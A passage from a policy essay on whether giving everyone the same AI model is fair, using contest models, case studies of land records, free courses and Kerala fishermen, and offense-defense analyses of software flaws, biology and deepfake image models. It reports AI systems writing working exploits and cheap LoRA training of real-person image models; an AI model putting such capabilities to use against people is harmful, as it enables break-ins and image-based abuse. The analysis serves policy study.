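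In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods, whose value to one person depends on having more than other people. One person who stands up at a concert gets a better view, but if everybody stands, nobody sees better and everyone gets tired. A job, a legal victory or a plot of land is also positional, since one person gets it only if others do not. Understanding a doctor's letter is not positional, because a patient loses nothing when other patients understand theirs. The same AI model can explain a lease to a tenant and draft the landlord's case for eviction, so most releases affect both kinds of good.

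Economists often describe contests for positional goods with a formula that Gordon Tullock made popular in 1980. If two parties have resources *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, the first party's chance of winning is

*p*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*r*</sup> / (*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*r*</sup> + *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>*r*</sup>)

The exponent *r* measures how strongly resources affect the result. At *r* = 0, each party has a 50% chance of winning. A party with twice its opponent's resources wins 67% of the time at *r* = 1, 80% at *r* = 2 and 89% at *r* = 3.

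The first party's odds of winning are (*x*<sub>1</sub>/*x*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*r*</sup>. If a shared tool doubles both parties' resources, the doubling cancels and the odds stay the same, as the shared model did in Zuckerberg's comparison of computing power. If the tool adds the same amount to both parties' resources, the weaker party's odds improve, because the addition is larger relative to what it already had. If the tool makes resources more decisive, *r* rises and the stronger party's odds improve.

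A real tool may do more than one of these things. Suppose a company has 2 units of legal help, its customer has 1, and a free AI lawyer adds 1 to each. At *r* = 1, the company's chance of winning falls from 67% to 60%. But AI might also raise *r* to 2, because a company that once ran out of useful work to pay human lawyers for can now buy any amount of extra research and argument. Its chance would then rise from 67% to 69%. The company gains whenever *r* ends up above about 1.7.

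Both sides can also lose. In Tullock's model, two equal parties competing for a prize worth *V* each spend *rV*/4, where *r* measures how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. For a prize of $100,000, each spends $25,000 at *r* = 1 and $50,000 at *r* = 2. Each party still wins half the time, but at *r* = 2 together they spend as much as the prize is worth. Nobody has measured *r* for AI in the courts, so these figures are only illustrative.

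### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg used the law as his leading example in Meta's August 2026 essay. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he argued, justice would be much fairer and more efficient than it is today, when the two sides often differ in skill and resources.

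The first half of this is right, but the second half conflicts with his argument that defenders will stay ahead of criminals because more computing power lets them "generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". More computing power must also help a company that sues its customer. Under his plan to auction extra computing power, both would have a superintelligent lawyer, but the company could pay for its lawyer to think longer. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, a commentary on the essay, makes this objection about large law firms.

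Giving everyone the same AI legal help might not make justice cheaper either. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes the documents that lawyers produce from the results that clients want. The outcome of a lawsuit often depends on whose lawyers are better, so if AI lets both sides write twice as many motions, each client may need twice as many to get the same result.

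Their main precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Searchable digital files could have made discovery cheaper, but there were also far more files to search. Lawyers could run up the other side's costs by demanding too many documents or by burying useful ones among thousands of others. The side with higher costs usually settles on worse terms, so these tactics can work even for a party with a weak case. Among very large US companies, the average yearly bill for big lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show how much of the increase was caused by digitization.

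Zuckerberg was concerned that the side in the wrong might win, and the contest formula can account for the strength of each side's case. Suppose the company still has twice its customer's resources, but the customer's case is three times as strong. Multiplying the customer's term by 3 gives the right-hand column below.

| *r* | Company's chance if the cases are equally strong | Company's chance if the customer's case is three times as strong |
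|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 80% | 57% |
| 3 | 89% | 73% |

The better case usually wins at *r* = 1, but the richer side usually wins at *r* = 2. Giving everyone a lawyer would make justice fairer only if it narrowed the gap in resources, or helped judges see the merits, by enough to outweigh the increase in *r*.

Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for people who have no lawyer. In the formula, a party with no resources always loses if *r* is above zero, so the first unit of help makes a very large difference. According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70% of Americans sued by debt collectors lose because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit and responding is not complicated. New York offers a checkbox form, but one of the boxes is for invoking "laches", the defense that the other side waited too long to sue. Any current AI model can explain the term in a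 sentence, if the laws against practicing law without a license allow it.

Cheap legal technology has already worked against these same defendants. It helped collectors buy up old debts and file suits in bulk, and the number of debt-collection suits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Some overwhelmed courts passed cases to assistants or relaxed their standards of evidence. A free AI lawyer would probably still leave most of these defendants better off, since almost any defense is better than losing by default. The courts would largely determine whether it also reduced the collectors' power over them. Judges can limit the length of filings, appoint a neutral expert instead of letting each side hire its own, or put an independent official in charge of discovery. These measures restrict what extra money can buy, which lowers *r*.

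### Land records in Karnataka

The southern Indian state of Karnataka has tried giving everyone the same information about a positional good, land. Until the early 2000s, about 9,000 village accountants kept the state's land records by hand and did not let the public see them. Chawla, the state official in charge of electronic government, describes this system in *Bhoomi*, which shares its name with the project that replaced it. A farmer who needed a copy of a record, usually to get a bank loan, waited between 3 and 30 days and typically paid a bribe of 100 to 2,000 rupees (about $2 to $43). Some landowners bribed accountants to put poor farmers' land in their own names.

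By 2002 the state had computerized 20 million records belonging to 6.7 million farmers. Anyone with an owner's name or a plot number could now buy a printed record at a government office for 15 rupees. In July 2002 an independent group, the Public Affairs Council, surveyed users of the old and new systems. Two-thirds of those who had used the old system had paid a bribe, compared with 3% of those who had used the new one. The average bribe fell from about 152 rupees to 3. After the fee, a typical farmer saved 134 rupees on each record.

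India TV reported another benefit. Wealthy families used to hold poor people's land documents as security for loans, and some tricked borrowers who couldn't read into putting their thumbprints on sale papers. Without records, the victims could not contest the sales in court.

Many farmers gained on the absolute test, but not everyone did. Chawla includes complaints from poor farmers who had to pay for a bus to town and sometimes queue for two days, and from people who could not read the forms for changing a record. In an early study of one office, 20 of 23 farmers preferred the old system, though mostly because of power cuts and other problems that the state later worked on.

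In 2007 Solomon Benjamin and colleagues reported much worse effects in the land market around Bangalore, where property developers were using the new records. Michael Gurstein, a scholar of community computing, made the study well known through an essay that Clift (2010), in *Gurstein*, circulated to a mailing list for open-government advocates. Gurstein wrote that middle- and upper-income people and companies were using the records to take land from the poor, by having surveyors and lawyers look for gaps in titles, mistakes in the paperwork and officials they might bribe. He argued that everyone could see the records but people benefited in proportion to the resources they already had.

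Raman explains the mechanism in more detail in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency*, drawing on the 2007 study and her own interviews. Property developers were among the main users of the records. Before the state opened them, a developer who wanted to assemble a large site had to find out who claimed each plot, which took contacts and years of local knowledge. With the digital records, a developer who knew a plot number could quickly learn the plot's legal status and whether anyone disputed it. Developers combined this information with money, physical force and knowledge of family crises to press owners to sell. Some owners told researchers that they felt weaker in bargaining because others could see their records.

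The state had also changed the law so that, after digitization, courts accepted only the digital record as proof of a claim to land. Many poorer people relied on other papers, such as an agreement signed in front of village elders, and these no longer counted. According to LSE's *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore* (2013), which summarizes a study by Raman and Benjamin, the project's architect credited its success partly to reducing more than 1,500 recognized forms of tenure to 256. Large developers and venture capitalists had lobbied for clear digital titles because they found it hard to put together sites for shopping malls and office parks.

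This change in the law is the best rival explanation for the harm. A family whose paper claim stops counting in court can lose its land whether or not strangers can look up the plot. Bangalore was also in a property boom, and Raman acknowledges that developers obtained land information before the records were open. Because the research consists mainly of interviews and observation, it shows how developers used the records, but not how many people lost land or whether they lost more than similar people in places without the project.

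The two bodies of evidence cover different people and different uses of the records. Farmers who need a record for a loan do not compete with each other, so cheap access helped them. A plot on the edge of Bangalore can have only one owner, and there the same record helped whoever could pay lawyers to act on it. Nobody measured whether the gap in wealth grew. On the power test, village accountants lost much of their power over farmers, while developers probably gained power over people with weak or disputed titles. Senior officials also gained power. *Control, de-politicization and the eState*, a long-running case study of Bhoomi, concludes that such systems mainly centralize control at the top of the bureaucracy.

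Gurstein wanted governments to pay attention to what people need in order to use open data, such as training, translation and affordable internet access. He did not conclude that governments should keep data closed. In Bangalore, people with disputed plots would have needed at least free legal help. Before releasing a model, an AI developer can likewise ask who would need help to avoid ending up worse off.

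### Free courses from Harvard and MIT

Free online courses met similar enthusiasm in the early 2010s, when advocates said they would democratize education. Harvard and MIT offered 68 of them between 2012 and 2014, and more than a million people took part. In *Democratizing Education?*, Hansen and Reich (2015) examined the 164,198 American participants aged 13 to 69 whose addresses they could match to a neighborhood of about 1,500 people.

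On average, participants lived in neighborhoods where the median household income was $69,641, about $12,000 above the national average. Among teenagers aged 13 to 17, for whom a free course might matter most, the difference was about $23,000. The odds of taking part were 27% higher with an extra $20,000 in neighborhood income, and 69% higher with an extra year of average schooling in the neighborhood.

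Income mattered much less once people had started. People living in neighborhoods about $30,500 richer had 44% higher odds of joining a course but only 6% higher odds of then earning a certificate. Teenagers were an exception. Those with a college-educated parent had odds of earning a certificate about 1.75 times as high as otherwise similar classmates without one. For adults, then, most of the inequality arose before the first lesson, in who heard about the courses, had time for them and thought they were for people like themselves. An AI developer who counts downloads will likewise miss the people who never consider downloading anything.

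Hansen and Reich write that a free technology may help poorer students more and close the gap, or help everyone while the gap widens. They thought their findings looked more like the second outcome, but could not establish this because they did not measure what anyone learned or earned. A certificate counts the same whether it goes to an engineer with two degrees who took the course for pleasure or to a teenager whose life it changed. Better-off families also buy more of almost every kind of education, so free courses might have been less unequal than whatever students would otherwise have used. The study also left out participants in other countries, some of whom had far fewer alternatives than participants in the United States.

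Two other findings give more support to the optimists. Hansen and Reich themselves recall the history of the American children's show *Sesame Street*. Early research found that advantaged children watched it more and learned at least as much from it, but later research found that it narrowed a gap in school readiness. *The Value of Non-Traditional Credentials in the Labor Market* (2024) described a randomized experiment on the course platform Coursera with people who had just earned certificates and either lived in developing countries or had no college degree. One group got reminders to post the certificate on LinkedIn and could do so in two clicks, while the other had to copy a link by hand. People in the first group were about 6% more likely to report a new job within a year, and the effect was larger for those with weaker job prospects.

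Everyone in that experiment already had the certificate, so the gain came from helping them use it. Some of that gain may have been other applicants' loss, since employers who notice one person's certificate may pass over someone else. On the absolute test, it is fair to conclude that free courses helped at least some people with few alternatives. The gap in use was large in the United States, and its effect on the gap in learning is unknown. There is little sign that free courses gave well-off students power over poorer ones, except where both applied for the same jobs or places at college.

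### Mobile phones and the price of fish

The best-known case of a widely available technology helping poor and rich alike comes from Kerala, India, where mobile phone companies extended their networks along the coast between 1997 and 2001. In *The Digital Provide* (2007), the economist Robert Jensen used weekly surveys of fishing boats and beach markets to compare places that had just got coverage with places that did not yet have it.

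Before phones, crews usually sold their catch at the nearest market because they couldn't learn prices elsewhere or visit several markets before the fish spoiled. On one morning in January 1997, 11 boats at one beach found no buyers and dumped their fish, while 27 buyers at markets within 15 kilometers were about to go home without any. Crews threw away between 5% and 8% of the average daily catch. Once the phone network arrived, they could call several markets from the sea and take the fish where buyers wanted it. Price differences between markets shrank sharply and the waste stopped. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8% on average, and the price of fish fell by about 4%.

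Phones were not free, and owners of larger boats were more likely to buy them. But crews without phones also gained, because boats with phones stopped landing their fish at markets that already had too much, which left more buyers for the other boats. This was the opposite of what happened around Bangalore. Customers who had never owned a phone also paid less for fish.

Later research has qualified this story without overturning it. Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell went back to Kerala's fishing communities and, in *Revisiting the Fishers of Kerala, India* (2013), found that whether phones helped people shop around for prices depended largely on the type of boat, whether several harbors were within reach, and whether the crew owed money to the agent who sold its fish. A fisherman who has to sell through a lender gains little from knowing that another market pays more. In a randomized trial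 in the western Indian state of Maharashtra, Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten sent market prices to farmers by text message and reported in 2012 that this had no significant effect on the prices those farmers received.

In Kerala, the fishermen's phones also changed the market for boats, with less equal results than in the market for fish. Jensen and Nolan Miller studied this change in *Market Integration, Demand, and the Growth of Firms* (2018). Crews who traveled to distant markets heard about builders there whose boats lasted longer, and they stopped buying automatically from the builder in their own village. The best builders won customers and expanded, while the worst went out of business. Buyers got better boats for their money, but a trade that once had many small local firms became more concentrated.

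The worst-off crews and fish buyers did better in absolute terms, at least where crews were free to choose a market. The gap between crews with and without phones probably grew at first, because phone owners gained more. Local fish buyers lost some of their power over crews because crews could now sell elsewhere, but lenders kept theirs. Among boatbuilders, the same technology let stronger builders push out weaker ones, which is hard to call unfair because they did it by building better boats.

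### Who gains from open AI models

These tests also apply to open-weight AI, both among the people who use models and among the companies that make them. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that open release can help a few American companies control the technology, which many of its supporters hope it will prevent. They accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and adapt models, but deny that this is enough to spread power.

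They point out that building and selling an AI product takes more than a model. It also takes enormous amounts of computing power, data, skilled labor, development software and a way to reach customers, and a few large companies control many of these. When such a company gives a model away, outsiders who improve it do unpaid work that fits the company's own systems. Start-ups that build on it may end up renting computers from the same company or its peers. A free model can also weaken a rival whose business is selling models.

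When something scarce becomes free, whoever owns the next scarce thing tends to profit, as happened in the music industry. *Seeing Like a Geek* (Crooked Timber, 2012), a critique of the open-data movement, noted that mass sharing of digital music broke the hold of the big record labels, and that Apple's iTunes then became the whole world's music store.

Downloads have since shifted away from the large American companies. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, between June 2020 and August 2025. The share belonging to Google, Meta and OpenAI fell sharply, replaced by independent developers, community groups and, in 2025, Chinese companies. Over the final year, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new models, slightly more than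 American developers did. Instead of training models from scratch, many of the newcomers compressed or adapted other people's, which closed models do not allow.

Usage data show a similar trend. OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to hundreds of models, reported in late 2025 that open models handled about a third of the text passing through it. Chinese open models rose from about 1% of the total in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers like to experiment and care about price, so big companies with long contracts probably shifted less toward open models.

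Meta's experience is the clearest evidence against the idea that giving models away entrenches the developer. Meta published the most influential American open models and can offer AI to billions of people through its own apps. Yet Chan and Ortutay reported in August 2026, in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that Meta had struggled to keep up with rivals that kept their models closed. Zuckerberg conceded in the essay that foreign laboratories "currently hold several advantages" in open models, which he blamed on restrictions on the data that American companies may use in training. Another explanation for China's rise is that its companies released good models at low prices while Meta's newer ones disappointed. Under either explanation, published weights gave challengers a way to enter the market.

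Widder, Whittaker and West's argument was about computing power and distribution, which downloads do not measure, so these figures do not refute it. Someone who switches from a closed American model to an open Chinese one may still run it on Nvidia chips in an Amazon or Microsoft data center. Alibaba, which makes the popular Qwen models, also runs a large cloud business. Longpre and colleagues warn that Qwen and DeepSeek may be the start of a new concentration of power.

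Most paying users have also stayed with closed models, even when cheaper open ones were good enough. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models handled an average of about 80% of the text on OpenRouter over their study period, although they cost about six times as much as open ones. Some customers were paying for convenience, trust or a contract with a supplier they already knew. Established companies keep those advantages after a comparable model becomes free.

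Being first is another. In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that competitors copy innovations within months but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given price. If so, a model's value to the companies that make and sell it depends partly on its lead over rivals, and falls as they catch up. In mid-2026, the leading open models were still some months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A company that publishes such a model gives the public something useful but takes away little of the leaders' advantage.

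By the absolute test, users of open models have done well, because they can pay less, keep their data at home and choose among many suppliers. The gap between the leading American companies and everyone else has narrowed more in making and distributing open models than in the market as a whole. Power has moved from a few American model makers towards Chinese ones and probably towards whoever owns the chips and data centers. Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, supports open AI and agrees with Zuckerberg that it is important. But he told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones, only Meta would benefit. He wanted as many competing developers as possible.

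## Whether equal access lets defense cancel attack

Even if a release gave everyone the same model, hardware and skill, attackers and defenders would use the model for different tasks, and one task might be much easier than the other. Defensive uses therefore might not offset harmful ones, as the third premise of the level-playing-field defense assumes they would. For example, matches let both an arsonist and a homeowner start a fire, but they don't help the homeowner put one out.

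### How equal forces give lopsided results

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with preventing it or repairing the damage. The idea comes from military studies, and *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) reviews several ways of measuring it. One is the ratio of attacker to defender spending that an attacker needs to win. If a country must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that has spent $1 million, the neighbor is safe when both spend the same amount. But if the country needs to spend only a third as much as its neighbor, it can win with equal spending. Giving both sides the same weapon therefore makes for an even fight only if the ratio is one to one.

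When both sides get the same tool, they can become more equal while each becomes harder to protect, as happened with cheap drones in Ukraine. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of open-weight release, notes that the drones' initial advantage faded once both armies had them, but that cheap attacks then forced expensive countermeasures.

The balance between attack and defense also depends on how a system is used. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that one AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. They expect that attackers will often have the easier task, since exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. A developer therefore can't show that defense cancels attack for a general-purpose model as a whole, only for each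 serious kind of misuse separately.

### What Shevlane and Dafoe would ask

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, sets out what determines whether publishing a discovery helps attackers or defenders more. The first factor is whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. If criminals already know about a flaw, publishing it mostly informs their victims. The same factor applies to defenders, who may also have found the flaw on their own.

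Attackers and defenders must then each be able to use what they read. Publishing a discovery most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply it but not to have made it themselves, because a beginner can't use it and a national intelligence agency may not need it.

Defense also depends on whether a fix exists, whether anyone has the resources to find it, and how quickly it reaches the people at risk. A browser maker can write a patch and send it to millions of computers within days. Mechanical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a method that lets anyone with the key to one door in a building work out the master key, using a few blank keys and a file. Some locksmiths had known the trick for years, so the news probably helped building managers more than it helped professional burglars, but managers who wanted to be safe had to replace the locks.

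Some discoveries don't involve a flaw that anyone could repair, such as the work on nuclear fission that the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish in 1939. Others can be used to exploit people. A program that imitates voices takes advantage of the trust people place in a relative's voice on the phone, and no software update can fix that. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed their ideas about openness from computer security, where fixes are unusually quick and cheap, and that those ideas may not hold elsewhere.

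Their framework concerns knowledge, but a model that can find a flaw may also be able to repair it, which a published description of the flaw can't do. This difference favors release, because open weights can give defenders some of the resources for finding a fix, though not a way to get it to everyone who needs it.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance between attack and defense changes as both sides invest more. They imagine a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall is nearly useless because the enemy can walk around it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much.

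They apply similar reasoning to zero-days, flaws in software that an attacker knows about and its makers and users don't. In their simplest model, a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, both at random. The number of flaws that the attacker can expect to find and the defender to miss is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With 20 flaws, if each side finds 2, the attacker can expect to have 1.8 that the defender missed. If each finds 10, that number rises to 5, because the defender can expect to have found only half of the attacker's flaws. If each finds 18, it falls back to 1.8, because the defender has missed only 2 flaws in total. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that growing investment on both sides favors attackers at first and defenders later. They treat better tools for finding flaws as an increase in both sides' investment, so the result is directly relevant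 to the release of a model.

The later phase begins only if defenders can cover every point of attack and full coverage actually stops the attacks. Missile defense probably does not meet both conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss, and if a ship fired enough of them to form a solid wall, they would collide with one another. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, 9% of the missiles get through. About one missile gets through in an attack of 10 and nine in an attack of 100, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors in the larger attack.

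*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a more recent model in which a defender can lose some of its initial advantage by investing more in AI, because the attacker's tools then have more AI to undermine. The earlier result assumes that the defender is buying repairs, which last if done properly, whereas this one assumes that it is buying AI systems that watch for intruders and can be fooled by them.

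### An example with 20 flaws

Take a program with 20 flaws. An attacker and a defender search it with the same tool, and each has the same probability *p* of finding any particular flaw, independently of the other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The probability that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is therefore

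1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))<sup>20</sup>

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

The attacker and the defender are equally capable in every row, but in some rows the program is fairly safe and in others it almost certainly has a hole. A release that raises *p* from 1% to 50% does great harm, and a later release that raises it from 50% to 99% does great good. The attacker is more likely than not to have a way in whenever *p* is between about 3.5% and 96.5%.

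Exact cancellation is possible but very unlikely. A release leaves the attacker's chance unchanged only if it has no effect on *p* or moves *p* from some value to 100% minus that value, such as from 1% to 99%. The developer of a model that moves *p* to 50% can't take credit for the safety that a much better model brings two years later, and that safety doesn't restore the money that thieves steal from people's accounts in the meantime.

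### What the example leaves out

The example has only one attacker and one defender. With ten independent attackers and still one defender, the chance that at least one attacker has a usable flaw rises from 18% to 86% at *p* = 1%. At *p* = 99%, the chance hardly changes, because the defender has fixed almost everything.

Adding defenders has a much larger effect. If ten defenders search independently and share their fixes, a single attacker's chance of finding an unfixed flaw at *p* = 50% falls from 99.7% to about 1%. Any one defender can fix a flaw for everyone, so a flaw stays usable only if all ten miss it. Even against ten attackers, the program has a usable flaw only about 2% of the time. This is the best argument for giving a tool to everyone, and it helps explain Altman's 2015 remark that good people contain bad ones by outnumbering them. The July 2026 open letter that Nvidia and many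 other companies signed makes a similar point when it mentions finding and fixing flaws "across many teams".

The calculation assumes that the defenders find different flaws. If all ten run the same model in the same way, they may find the same ones, and ten defenders would be little better than one. But an attacker who runs that model will also find those flaws, which the defenders will already have fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favors the defender. It would help defenders most with popular models and least against an attacker who retrains the model to search where others don't.

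The assumption that the defender fixes every flaw it finds is more doubtful. If the defender fixes only a fraction *f* of them, the attacker can use any given flaw with probability *p*(1 − *fp*). At *p* = 99%, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding a way in if the defender fixes four out of five, compared with 18% if the defender fixes them all. If *f* is one half or less, every improvement in the tool helps the attacker.

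Several papers suggest that software flaws now take longer to repair than to find. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argues that AI makes finding flaws cheaper for defenders but doesn't give the maintainers of open-source software any more time or money to check reports, write patches and release them. Many of the extra reports are worthless, but maintainers still have to read them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company whose repair queue overflows. In the model, overloaded staff get worse at telling urgent problems from trivial ones, and the unrepaired flaws help attackers move from one connected system to the next.

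Some organizations won't search for flaws at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only defenders who invest. Large technology companies routinely do. A small-town hospital with an overworked technician and ten-year-old machines may not, so the same release could make the technology company safer and the hospital less safe.

Nothing in the example takes time, either. In reality, a patch can reveal a flaw before users receive it, because an attacker can study what changed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working exploits for six Firefox releases from security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. An attacker may need even less information. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) relays the experience of a programmer whose AI agents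 found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public patch came out. Open-source projects have often kept a flaw secret among a few people while they prepare a fix, and that practice works less well if a rumor is enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) presents a model in which a small change in defenders' speed relative to attackers' affects the risk of a break-in as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders can gain time in some ways that attackers can't. They can lock an account after several wrong passwords, slow down large transfers of data, or require a person to approve anything risky. Defenders can use these measures even without an AI model.

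Finally, programmers keep adding new flaws, and not every flaw leads to a successful attack, because an attacker who exploits one may meet another barrier or set off an alarm. We therefore can't use the example to predict how many people a release will hurt, but it does show that equal capability alone doesn't keep that number down.

### One AI system in both jobs

Until recently, most of this argument was theoretical. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* by having the same AI systems attack and defend. In five software environments whose flaws and fixes were not public, a system had to either write a working exploit or repair the flaw without breaking the program. A grading program scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

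Repair scored higher than attack in two environments (0.50 against 0.33, and 0.38 against 0.32). Attack scored higher in the other three, by wider margins (0.19 against 0, 0.33 against 0, and 0.60 against 0.08). Results also varied by system. Kimi K3, the Chinese model whose release prompted the July letter, averaged 0.52 at attack and 0.13 at repair, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was better at repair.

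The researchers also tested three systems on 209 flaws that were already public. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 of them and repaired 175. Its GPT-5.5, with the same supporting software, exploited 201 and repaired 178. Switching from the first model to the second therefore gave an attacker 40 more successes and a defender three more. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired only 120.

Many repairs were also incomplete. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 testing periods in which a defender's work had stopped the original exploit, and in 92 of them (18%) another exploit still succeeded. Some periods overlapped or involved unfinished work, so this isn't a failure rate for finished patches, but it is still a reason to doubt that a defender who finds a flaw always fixes it.

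The study has three limits. Writing an exploit and writing a safe repair have different standards of success, so equal scores on the two tasks would not mean equal power to attack and defend. The researchers chose software they knew well rather than a random sample. The AI also worked alone, whereas a company with good engineers would check and correct the AI's patches. Still, people who run such a model without expert help can't assume that it will repair software as well as it exploits it.

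CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will favor offense or defense in cyberspace. It thought defenders could gain the advantage if AI can reliably do the work that now overwhelms them, but called this "far from guaranteed". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to decide which side is ahead, since the goal either way is to move the balance further toward defense. That is sensible advice for governments, but a developer who justifies equal access by claiming that defense cancels attack needs to know which side is ahead, because the justification fails if attackers are. The record of published hacking tools, discussed next, offers more direct evidence than models or tests.

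### Encryption, which protects its users

Strong encryption is close to being a tool that everyone can safely have. A person with the key can read a message in a fraction of a second, but someone without it may have to try one key after another. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys and adds almost nothing to the owner's work. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

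Having the same encryption software doesn't help an attacker read a defender's messages, as long as nobody finds a shortcut for breaking the encryption. The protection is easy to spread because an app can encrypt messages without its users learning any mathematics, and each additional user makes using encryption less suspicious.

Criminals also use encryption to hide their messages from the police, and ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s for similar reasons, then largely abandoned the restrictions around 2000. But shops, banks, journalists and hospitals use the same mathematics every day to keep thieves out. The publishers of encryption software can therefore make a better case than almost anyone else that defense cancels attack, and their case doesn't depend on users having equal money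 or skill.

Tests by Heldt and colleagues provide only indirect evidence for the same conclusion. In their two cryptographic environments, AI systems scored higher at repairing flawed designs than at attacking them, by 0.60 in one and 0.20 in the other. The tests concerned mistakes in encryption software, so they don't measure the effects of making encryption widely available.

### Biology, where a cure may take years

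A vaccine is a kind of patch, but it can't be delivered over the internet. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, so even if AI had made the design stage instant, it would have saved less than a week. US regulators authorized the first Covid vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December, after trials on tens of thousands of people. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and nurses had to give them.

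*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that defenders who have a better model than attackers can often use it to stay ahead, but that this advantage doesn't help much when the defenders' problem is harder. For example, even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

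An attacker also has physical work to do. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial struggled to grow cells and assemble DNA even with AI's help, and a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and avoid infecting themselves. Good masks and ventilation work against any airborne germ, and governments can put them in place before an outbreak. These are reasons to think an attack is unlikely, but they don't show that defensive uses of the same model would offset one, because nobody needs the model's weights to install ventilation.

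### Intimate images, where the same tool is no protection

Against some kinds of misuse, the tool offers almost no defense. A woman whose classmate makes a fake nude photograph of her gains nothing from owning the same image generator. She could make a fake of him, but that would be retaliation and wouldn't remove the first picture. Detection software might prove that the picture is fake, but the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows that.

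In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how widely such tools had spread on Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites where people share AI models. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which marks models made to produce pictures of a particular real person. Users downloaded these models 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

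The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open image models. They identified 2,083 that depicted real people, and 2,008 of those (96%) depicted women. None of the descriptions mentioned the person's consent. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Making such a model takes little skill or money. The usual method, called LoRA, trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. Creators reported using as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, training takes 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released the base model Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The timing suggests that a better base model made the problem worse, though the study can't rule out other causes.

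These figures count tools and don't measure how many people were victimized. Hawkins and colleagues made no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and couldn't see what other people made. Someone who downloads a model may make one harmless portrait or a thousand abusive pictures. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", and very few had explicit tags such as "nude". But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so creators had a reason to avoid sexual tags. The study also left out privately shared models.

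Someone defending the release could reply that when everyone knows photographs are easy to fake, a woman whose real pictures leak can plausibly say they are fake. That may help some victims a little, but it does nothing for women who would otherwise never have appeared in such a picture. The benefit also comes from public knowledge of the technology, which people could have even if no one could download it.

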